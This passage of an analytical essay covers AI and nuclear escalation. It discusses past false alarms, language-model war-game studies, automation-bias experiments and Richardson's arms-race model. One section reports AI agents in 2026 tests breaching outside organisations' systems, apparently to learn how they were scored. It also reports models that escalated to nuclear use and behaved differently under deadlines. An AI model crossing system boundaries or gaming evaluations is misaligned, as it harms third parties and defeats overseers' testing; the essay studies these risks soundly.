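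The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors, as Rodriguez recounts, but he reported a false alarm instead. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings. With the invented figures in the table, five independent alarms would make an attack almost certain, but these five came from the same system and had the same cause, so they provided little more evidence than one. Petrov decided without any such calculation, because he thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and he did not fully trust a new system.

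These cases are good evidence that warning systems produce convincing errors and that several displays can repeat a single mistake, but they are weaker evidence about AI. The failures came from a misplaced simulation, a cheap chip and reflected light, and AI might have recognized some of them sooner. It is also uncertain how close any of them came to causing a war. Petrov's superiors could have waited for their ground radars, which would have shown nothing.

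Three alarms that ended well don't show that the safeguards are reliable, because if one of them had led to a nuclear war, few people would be left to study the others. The officers all had some reason for doubt that did not depend on the faulty system. In 1979 it was a telephone call to the radar sites, and in 1983 it was Petrov's idea of how a real war would begin. An officer who receives a single assessment from software that has already merged the sensor data may have neither reason for doubt.

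### AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that were set up wrongly, and it reported a fourth incident in September. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

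OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, and in late September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Anthropic halted its external cyber tests. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies, though Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In September the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents.

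These incidents support the argument in one respect. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The attack began on 11 July, and the company took until 20 July to establish that its own agents had probably carried it out. A government that found an intruder in its military networks during a crisis might not wait nine days before blaming a rival. The Forge makes the general point that a machine's error can cause escalation when the other side mistakes it for a deliberate act.

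However, the escalation did not happen. The main victims were private organisations, none of them had missiles, and no government treated the intrusions as an act of war. The agents also had more freedom than most AI products that armed forces use, because they could choose their own steps over a long period. The incidents show that such agents can cross boundaries without orders, but we cannot infer from them how a state would respond to an intrusion into its nuclear command.

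### Human decisions, circuit breakers and better information

Drexler gives a strong reason to doubt that AI components could draw governments into a war. He accepts that competition will push armed forces to automate fast tactical tasks, such as guiding missiles, but he sees little pressure to hand strategy over to AI. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a leader loses little by choosing among them. People can spend years working out even a plan for an immediate response, as they have with American nuclear strategy. He also expects senior officials to keep their authority because they want to.

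Drexler is probably right that leaders will keep the final decision, but this protects them less than it seems to. He suggests that a leader in a hurry could look through a menu of options and choose quickly by instinct, which is safe only if the options are good. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, points out that political leaders will receive their information and military options from commanders who already share decisions with computers. Software may have settled which threats appear in the briefing before a question reaches the president. Drexler also warns that when developers compete for customers, advice that appeals to people can win out over advice that is good for them. Eckersley therefore recommends that armed forces avoid even systems that leave the choice to a person but shape it through algorithmic recommendations. That would rule out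 much of what Maven does, and an army that followed his advice would give up real benefits.

A more practical response is to build in delays. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes military circuit breakers, modelled on the rules that stock markets adopted after 2010. If fighting passed a set intensity, the breaker would automatically restrict what AI systems could do. This could work well against an accidental exchange of fire between two patrols, where a pause of a few minutes would let officers talk to each other.

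It is harder to see a circuit breaker working in a serious war. No authority can halt two hostile armies at once, the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone. A country whose breaker tripped would lose some of its tools just as the fighting got worse, and an enemy who knew the threshold could trigger it deliberately. A breaker that limited attacks but left defences running would weaken the country less, so a state might accept it even without a promise from its rival. Slower procedures for nuclear weapons are easier still to accept for a state whose forces can survive a first strike, because it gives up almost nothing by waiting.

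AI could also prevent wars by giving governments better information. If software reduced the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of attack after a single alarm would rise from 1% to 50%, the same increase a second independent alarm would give. Software could also compare reports and flag that a supposed military base has a playground. More information would have calmed people down in 1979 and 1983, and it would probably do the same in many future alarms.

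Better information can make a crisis safer or more dangerous, depending on what it reveals. A government has less reason to strike first if it can see that its rival is not preparing an attack. Seeing exactly where the rival's missiles are gives it more reason to strike first, and the rival knows this. The same satellites and image-recognition software can supply both kinds of information.

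## What war games and surveys show about AI advice in a crisis

How a decision-support system presents a leader's options can change which ones look reasonable. Suppose a rival's troops are gathering on a border and the system offers four responses, three of them air strikes of different sizes. The smallest strike would look moderate next to the two larger ones, but extreme on a list with three kinds of negotiation.

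Advice can also make a leader more confident than the facts justify. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a concern that defence planners will rely on brittle recommendations whose basis they cannot inspect. A forecast of quick victory could be especially dangerous. Suppose a leader values a quick victory at 10 points, a long war at minus 20 and peace at zero. If p is the chance of a quick victory, attacking is worthwhile only when 10p − 20(1 − p) is above zero, so p must exceed two-thirds. The leader will hold back if generals estimate 60% but attack if software estimates 75%, so an error of 15 percentage points would be enough to start a war. The Belfer Center treats software that predicts battle outcomes very precisely as hypothetical, though war-gamers can already use prototypes.

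The best evidence that new technology raises hopes of an easy way out of a crisis comes from war games about cyber weapons. Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes a game that put players on the brink of nuclear war with no clear way to win or back down. Some received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. They were told that its effects were uncertain, but they wished the uncertainty away and used it. Players with little nuclear expertise were more likely to do this and to attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal.

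Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's war-gaming programme, thinks AI could have a similar effect, partly because companies design many AI assistants to inspire confidence. She also expects authoritarian leaders who distrust their officers to turn to AI that supports what they already want. But the players in her war games were judging a weapon, not taking advice from software, so her argument about AI is an inference. An unbiased forecast could also make a leader less optimistic.

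### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

The best-known recent experiment had no human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

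Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced what it would do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action, up to 1,000 for all-out war, but the models received only verbal descriptions.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The exception was GPT-5.2 playing against itself. Counting both sides of the games against copies, each model played a leader 14 times:

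| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". He suggests that they may lack the fear that held back leaders such as Kennedy and Khrushchev. Alternatively, he says, people may be less restrained than they seem, since the norm against nuclear use hasn't been tested under enough pressure.

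The rules of the game probably explain part of the result. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. A model that made a concession while its opponent attacked would therefore lose territory automatically, and the scoring did not offset that loss by counting civilian deaths or the reactions of voters and allies. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a model could still win that way. Real leaders can also gain by escalating, but they do not know in advance how much they will gain.

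Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than that of the other models. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six times it played a leader, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight times it played and won six of the games. GPT-5.2 might have passed as a cautious adviser in a safety test without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario.

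The all-out wars in Payne's game also need to be interpreted with caution, because the number of accidents mostly reflects the probability that Payne chose. Under the game's accident rule, a nuclear action had a 5–15% chance of turning into something more severe than the model had chosen. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of this rule, while Gemini did so once, deliberately. One forum post, titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, bases its ratio on these three cases, though it includes a warning to look closely at how Payne designed the accidents. At a 10% risk per action, ten nuclear actions would give a 65% chance of at least one accident.

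Payne considers the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War leaders. He replies that each model played both countries, and that the models behaved very differently from each other in the same setting. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the setting or the rules could still have pushed all three towards nuclear use, since all three played under them.

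He also says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that 21 games are too few to be confident about every finding. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer-reviewed. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, calls the study thoughtful and more carefully qualified than most headlines about it.

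In September, a smaller experiment produced much more restraint. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. The players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave one country extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms.

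League and Dawson suggest that the goals of a game may matter more than any tendency in the model. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they cite, instead blame the text that models learn from, which contains far more about deterrence and coercion than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They admit that they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's. But if an instruction to win is enough to produce nuclear strikes, the way a staff officer words a request to a real system matters a great deal.

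It is also unclear whether people would have done much better in Payne's game. He compares the models with the historical record, in which no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. It would be fairer to compare them with people playing the same game, who also risk nothing. CSIS's *The Coming Storm* describes games about the war in Ukraine spreading. Most human players in those games felt a pull to escalate, even though they expected to gain little from it.

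### How wording and scoring change the results

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) comes closer to testing AI advice than experiments in which a model plays a head of state. Nine models act as strategic adviser to a country, Alpha, that competes with Beta for a fictional resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Each model reads the same account of nine rounds of rising tension, then recommends one action for the tenth and last round, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch that eliminates Beta).

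Fixing the first nine rounds means that an opponent's moves cannot cause differences in the answers. It also makes the situation unusual, because Beta cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons and there is no later round in which Alpha might regret the launch. When Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, so American and Japanese officers who consulted the same model in the same crisis might receive different advice.

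*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording or rerunning a crisis prompt changed models' decisions. The benchmark tries to measure this instability by repeating each question, shuffling the order of the answers, and adding framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. It also covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, so it measures how readily models choose negotiation as well as force.

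The year before, CSIS researchers had published a broader test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). They gave seven models 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Because the scenarios were separate questions with no opponent to respond, the benchmark compares what the models tend to recommend without showing how a crisis would develop. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the method is now more useful than the rankings.

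Much of this work follows *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with five language models. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models showed some escalation, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some of the simulated countries built up arms in response to each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

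Rivera and colleagues gave a nuclear action 60 points, a violent one 28 and an act of military posturing 4. These weights are defensible because a nuclear strike is much worse than a naval exercise, but a different scale could change which model looked most dangerous. Counts of each action are easier to compare between studies because they don't need weights.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused this design with two simple, non-technical changes that substantially reduced escalation throughout the game. It concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Both experiments can be right, since offices that use these models may not make the same changes. But the second experiment makes it hard to treat a single escalation rate as a fixed property of a model.

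*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared how national-security experts and language models responded to the same crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on whether they first simulated a discussion among advisers or stated their actions immediately. The simulated discussions contained little real argument between the players, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background. Payne says the study found models significantly more aggressive than experts, but the result varied with the model and the format.

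The models were sometimes cautious. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game went 40 turns without a nuclear strike, although one side was slowly losing territory. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) tested whether a model would advise putting more money into a business investment that had gone badly, a mistake people often make. After losses, the model advised this in only 63 of 1,000 cases, and never when the executive it was advising wanted to invest more. Such resistance would be useful to a government losing a war, but nobody has shown that it carries over from investments to battles.

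### People who receive AI advice

None of these simulations involved a person who had to decide whether to follow the software. Surveys and laboratory tasks can measure how people make that choice, though usually with much simpler decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had ten seconds or less to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

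On the easier tasks, where a careful person could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer because of the AI in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%). The public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Those totals seem to include trials in which the AI was right. Each person did five easier tasks, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, so 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 reported. For wrong advice alone, the study's statistical model gives estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. These estimates of automation bias are roughly double the rates from the raw totals, though the cadets still did much better than the public.

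Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, would have had correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these as rejections. The cadets scored 77% in the practice round, so many of them had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone may keep an answer out of confidence rather than distrust. If the count also includes people who agreed with the AI, the 45% figure is weak evidence of distrust.

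Ignoring good advice can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The cadets responded similarly to AI and human advisers. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, and trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible outside the laboratory. But in the experiment, the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others. An exaggerated claim about testing could mislead an officer in the same way.

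Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study cannot prove it, because the cadets were also better at the task to begin with. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers. Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds is also closer to a radar operator's job than to a president's.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make some officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

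People may also prefer an adviser without following its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (November 2026) had people discuss a donation to charity with a language model or another person. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but their final donations did not differ from those of people who had received no advice. When the researchers asked the model directly what to do with the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. A model's own choice may therefore be a poor guide to what people do after it advises them, which is a problem for predicting a president's behaviour from Payne's games. However, donating to charity is a calm and familiar decision, and a leader who does not understand a crisis might rely on advice much more.

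Earlier games did put people alongside machines. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported on a workshop at RAND, an American research organisation, where experts worried that commanders might launch strikes on advice from misinformed AI assistants. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) described a RAND game in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A game like this can reveal a danger that planners had overlooked, but it cannot show how often it would occur. Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios. The later simulations can repeat a crisis hundreds of times, but mostly by leaving out human players.

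### A more informative experiment

A better test would return the decisions to people and vary only the advice they receive. Teams of officials and officers would play the same crisis, randomly assigned to have no adviser, a human adviser, an AI adviser, or an AI adviser that also showed how uncertain it was. American national-security practitioners took part in the survey experiments in *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022), so such people will take part in research. The materials could follow those in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), which gave six language models the same briefings and choices that business students had received in four geopolitical simulations.

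Each team would record its preferred action, its estimate of the chance of a quick victory, and the number of casualties it expected, both before and after the advice. If the AI made teams attack more often, these answers would help researchers tell whether it did so by making them more optimistic or by changing the options they considered. In some games, the advice should contain an error that a careful team could find. Players don't face the risks of a real war, but researchers could at least pay them for accurate forecasts.

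The experiment would also need to vary the details that changed the earlier results: the goal, the deadline, the wording and language of the prompt, and whether players choose from a menu. League and Dawson complain that most war games labeled analytic lack proper control groups and have too few runs to test their findings statistically.

The number of people required helps to explain why. Suppose 20% of teams without an adviser choose to attack, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% with the usual statistical test. They would need about 290 teams in each group. With four people per team, the four groups would need about 4,640 people, most of them with demanding government jobs. Language models can play the same number of games without human players.

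## How a technology with civilian uses changes an arms race

The forces a leader can use in a crisis depend on years of budgets, which governments set partly in response to what their rivals buy. France and Germany could count the railway lines on each other's side of the border. A rival's AI capacity is harder to measure, because much of what it might use in a war is in commercial data centres. A simple model from the early twentieth century helps show when fear of such civilian capacity only makes an arms race bigger and when it prevents the race from levelling off.

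### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist and a Quaker, known for his work on the mathematics of weather. He began to write equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, as Smith (2020) recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. If x and y are the armaments of two hostile countries, the equations are:

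dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which the first country's armaments grow. The term ky is its reaction to the rival's armaments, and k measures how strong that reaction is. Richardson called the term −ax fatigue. The more weapons a country already has, the more they cost to keep, which slows further growth. The constant g is grievance, the hostility or ambition that would lead the country to arm even if its rival had no weapons. In the second equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for the other country.

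The race settles if the product of the two countries' fatigue rates, ab, is greater than the product of their reaction rates, kl. If both countries have a fatigue rate of 0.5, a reaction rate of 0.3 and a grievance of 10, each country's level of arms, x, stops growing when 0.3x − 0.5x + 10 = 0, which gives x = 50. At that level, reaction to the rival adds 15 units a year and grievance adds 10, while fatigue takes away 25.

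This race settles because each country's reaction (0.3) is weaker than its fatigue (0.5). The ratio of the two is 0.6, so if one country adds 10 units and keeps them, its rival eventually adds 6. The first country then adds 3.6 more, the rival adds about 2.2, and the responses soon become too small to matter.

### Adding civilian capacity

Now suppose that each country also fears the other's civilian capacity, such as data centres and drone factories, and counts it as a fixed stock equal to 20 units of armaments. This fear adds 0.3 × 20, or 6 units a year, to its arms building, so g rises from 10 to 16. The race still settles, but at 80 units of weapons per country instead of 50. The increase of 30 units is larger than the 20 units of civilian capacity that caused it.

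The outcome is worse if civilian capacity grows with military spending. An order for military drones might pay for a factory that sells drones to farmers in peacetime and could switch back to military production in a war. If each unit of military spending brings civilian capacity that the rival counts as 0.8 of a unit, the rival reacts to 1.8 units for each unit of military spending. Its reaction rate k rises from 0.3 to 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54, above the fatigue rate of 0.5. Each response is 8% larger than the one before, so the race no longer settles. Starting from 50, each country has about 198 units after ten years and 418 after twenty.

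| Civilian capacity the rival counts for each military unit | Reaction rate k | Level at which the race settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 71 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 125 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | Never settles |

The race stops settling once the rival counts more than two-thirds of a unit. At 0.6 it still settles, but at ten times the original level, and the countries need about 35 years to get halfway there, so ministers living through it could hardly tell it from a race that never ends.

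In this example, the race stabilizes if at least one government doesn't count the other's civilian capacity. If only the first country counts it, ab (0.25) exceeds kl (0.162), so the race settles with the first country at 118 units and its rival at 91.

Companies are building AI data centres quickly and mainly for their own customers, so neither the fixed stock nor the stock that grows with military orders describes AI very well. Suppose instead that the feared civilian stock starts at 20 units and grows by 10% a year whatever the armed forces do. With the original reaction rate of 0.3, each country's armaments then rise from 50 units to about 100 in ten years and 186 in twenty. Their budgets look much like those of an unstable race, but the two countries are not provoking each other into a spiral, and their armaments would level off if civilian growth stopped.

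All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much of a rival's commercial AI a defence ministry counts as a military threat.

### What the model leaves out

Richardson's model leaves out strategy. He wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A government that does think might hold back because it expects the rival to respond, or arm very fast in the hope that the rival will give up. The model also leaves out the decision to go to war. Richardson suggested that runaway growth in arms could lead to war, but Smith points out that it could also lead to bankruptcy.

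Richardson tested his idea on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 and found roughly the exponential growth he expected. This is weak support, because pressure from domestic arms manufacturers or a shared fear of a third country could produce the same curve. Most later surveys found only limited evidence of such stable equations. From 1962 to 1997, India and Pakistan fitted better than most pairs of countries, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

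The number of countries can also change the result. With a fatigue rate of 0.5 and a reaction rate of 0.3, any two countries settle at 50. Three countries that each fear the other two do not settle, because each reacts at a combined rate of 0.6, which exceeds the fatigue rate. The United States, China and Russia might therefore have trouble stopping even if any two of them could stop on their own.

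The economists Brito and Intriligator, whom Smith cites, argued in 1999 that Richardson's approach fails for weapons with increasing returns, where each extra unit of effort yields more than the last. Military AI may be like this, since a program that guides one drone is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy onto 10,000 others. Under increasing returns, the same two rivals might settle at either a high or a low level of armaments, and an agreement could move them from one to the other. The leading country also tends to pull further ahead in the technology it has chosen, which gives weaker opponents a reason to fight by other means, such as terrorism.

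The model is therefore better for sorting arguments than for forecasting. Someone who says that civilian AI will cause an arms race should be able to say whether it adds to a constant fear, strengthens each side's reactions or keeps growing, because these have different consequences.

### Offence and defence

Richardson's equations don't explain why the reaction rate takes the value it does. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave a reason why it might be high or low. He asked how much a state has to spend to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack it. If 60 cents is enough, defence has the advantage, and responses shrink as in the first example. If it takes $1.50, offence has the advantage, and both sides can keep spending without either feeling safe.

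Jervis also asked whether it is better to attack or to wait, given existing forces. This is the question of crisis stability.

The danger also depends on whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis combined this with the balance between offence and defence to describe four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
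| States cannot tell offensive from defensive weapons | The most dangerous case: protecting yourself looks the same as preparing to attack | States still alarm each other, but modest forces can make both safe |
| States can tell them apart | States can arm without alarming each other, and an aggressor's purchases give warning, but aggression may pay | The safest case: peaceful states can show what they are by what they buy |

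Most AI belongs in the top row because the same program can serve attack or defense. A program that spots an invading column, for example, can also pick targets for an invasion. A rival must first work out whether the program is military at all, which makes it harder to verify compliance with any agreement that needs checking.

It is less clear whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that drones seem to be making the front lines in Ukraine more static, because each army can see the other gathering troops for an assault. The political scientist James Fearon expects the same effect more generally in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors can find them and more accurate weapons can hit them. But he also notes that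 drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, so an army that adopts a new technology early can win territory with it before others catch up.

Costs at sea have been more lopsided. According to Scharre, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Ukraine was defending its coast, but another country could use the same boats to attack a neighbour's port, so cheap weapons that destroy expensive ones do not always favour the defender.

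Governments' beliefs about the balance can matter as much as the balance itself. Before 1914 railways mostly helped defenders, but generals still planned for quick offensives. With AI, governments will have even less evidence to judge the balance by, because a general can count a rival's aircraft but, as Scharre says, cannot easily find out whose drone-swarm software is better without fighting.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

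Nuclear weapons partly reverse the usual meaning of offence and defence, because a missile that is sure to survive an attack discourages a first strike, while a sensor that can find the missile encourages one. The nuclear powers hide many of their missiles on submarines and truck-mounted mobile launchers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI could produce a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and might also locate every mobile launcher.

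AI could cause an arms build-up long before it could do either of those things. For example, a government might have 100 mobile missiles, expect a rival to find 10 in an attack, and consider the remaining 90 enough to deter one. If new software let the rival find 55% of the missiles, the government would need 200 to expect 90 to survive.

The rival sees that the government's arsenal has doubled to 200 missiles. The government could use all of them in a first strike, so the rival's forces are less safe and the rival has reason to build more missiles too. Both arsenals grow although neither government wants a war.

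Something similar has already happened with missile defence. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting defences against long-range missiles. Fearon writes that Russian worries about those defences seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could reach an enemy coast without going near an interceptor. Russia was concerned about numbers, but it also developed a new kind of weapon, and a state that feared for its submarines might do the same.

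Serious technical obstacles make it doubtful that AI could expose a whole nuclear force. An attacker would have to find every submarine and launcher at about the same time and destroy them before any could fire. If the attacker had a 99% chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, and the misses were independent, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only about 37%, and a single survivor could destroy a city. Even with better software, the attack would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as planned, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. Edward Geist, a researcher whose 2023 book Fearon cites, argues that combining the data from all the sensors may be too hard for any computer if the defender uses enough decoys.

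The defender can also move its launchers at random or keep more of its bombers in the air. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could hunt them.

Some of these measures protect a force without making it more threatening, which would spare both sides a build-up. Decoys could still prompt one, because a rival whose satellites mistake fake launchers for real ones will overcount the launchers and may buy more missiles in response.

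The technical doubts are a strong reason not to expect a successful first strike, but a weaker reason not to expect larger arsenals, because a cautious government will add missiles even if it only loses confidence that enough of them would survive an attack. Fearon accepts this, and warns that the measures states take to restore their ability to retaliate could be costly and dangerous. He thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely, and worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

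### Is there an AI arms race?

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, says there is no AI arms race, although many politicians and journalists talk about one. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which an arms race involves two or more rivals of roughly similar strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. By Wallace's figures, military budgets normally grow by 4% to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%.

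Scharre's main evidence was how little the American armed forces were spending on AI. Bloomberg Government estimated that the 2020 defence budget included about $5 billion for AI research and development, or 0.7% of the total. In his October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1%, again based on an older Bloomberg estimate, and said that this was "not even a priority".

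That figure is out of date. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked in April 2026 for $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure in the 2027 budget year. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) also lists $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are secret, and $500 million for projects meant to speed up the use of AI across the department. The share of the $1,450 billion request depends on what counts as AI:

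| What the total includes | Amount requested | Share of the request |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, AI-enabled deterrence and AI projects | $48.9 billion | 3.4% |
| AI together with joint command and control, as the trade publication MeriTalk reports it | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| The $48.9 billion for AI together with the main drone programme | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |

Even the lowest of these shares is nearly five times Scharre's figure for 2020, but the comparison is rough. Scharre's estimate covered only research and development, while most of the new money is for computing infrastructure. MeriTalk also describes the $46 billion as part of a multi-year effort, so comparing it with one year's budget overstates the annual share. The drone programme includes $13.5 billion for logistics and $14.4 billion for defences against drones.

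These are also requests that Congress had not approved. The department put the whole $102.5 billion in the part of its budget that, according to DefenseScoop (2026), depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority.

By Wallace's test, which concerns total military spending, the United States looks more like a country in an arms race than it did in 2021. MeriTalk reports that the 2027 defence request is 44% above the previous year's budget. But the definition requires at least two countries to be accelerating, and China's official military budget grew by 7.2% in 2025. Outside analysts believe China spends more than it declares, so the level of its spending is uncertain, and the growth rate is slightly less uncertain. The American request also covers munitions, ships and barracks repairs, much of which would be in the budget without any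 competition over AI. Scharre is therefore probably still right by Wallace's definition, though the share of spending is no longer his best evidence.

He prefers to call it a competition over adoption. In the interview he assumed that the leading American AI companies were six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, while the American armed forces were five or perhaps ten years behind the companies. If so, a one-year lead in the laboratory matters much less than learning how to use the technology. This is close to Ding and Dafoe's view of electricity. By replacing Claude, the Pentagon showed that it can get new models quickly, but the reported over-reliance on Maven before the Minab strike suggests that learning to use them well takes longer.

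The historian Niall Ferguson uses the word "race" much more freely than Scharre. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, and calls for arms control between the two countries. Both races are over AI itself, including all its civilian uses, so he and Scharre are partly talking about different things.

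Scharre argues that counting private investment would make the term "arms race" even less suitable, since most of that money does not go into weapons. But Richardson's model suggests that what matters is how much of the investment a rival treats as a threat. Ferguson mentions capital spending on AI of up to $9 trillion over the next five years, or $1.8 trillion a year, which is more than the entire Pentagon request. If half of that were American and a Chinese planner counted a tenth of the American half as military capacity, it would come to $90 billion a year, almost twice what the Pentagon requested under the heading of AI. China would respond to that spending even if the planner were wrong to count it.

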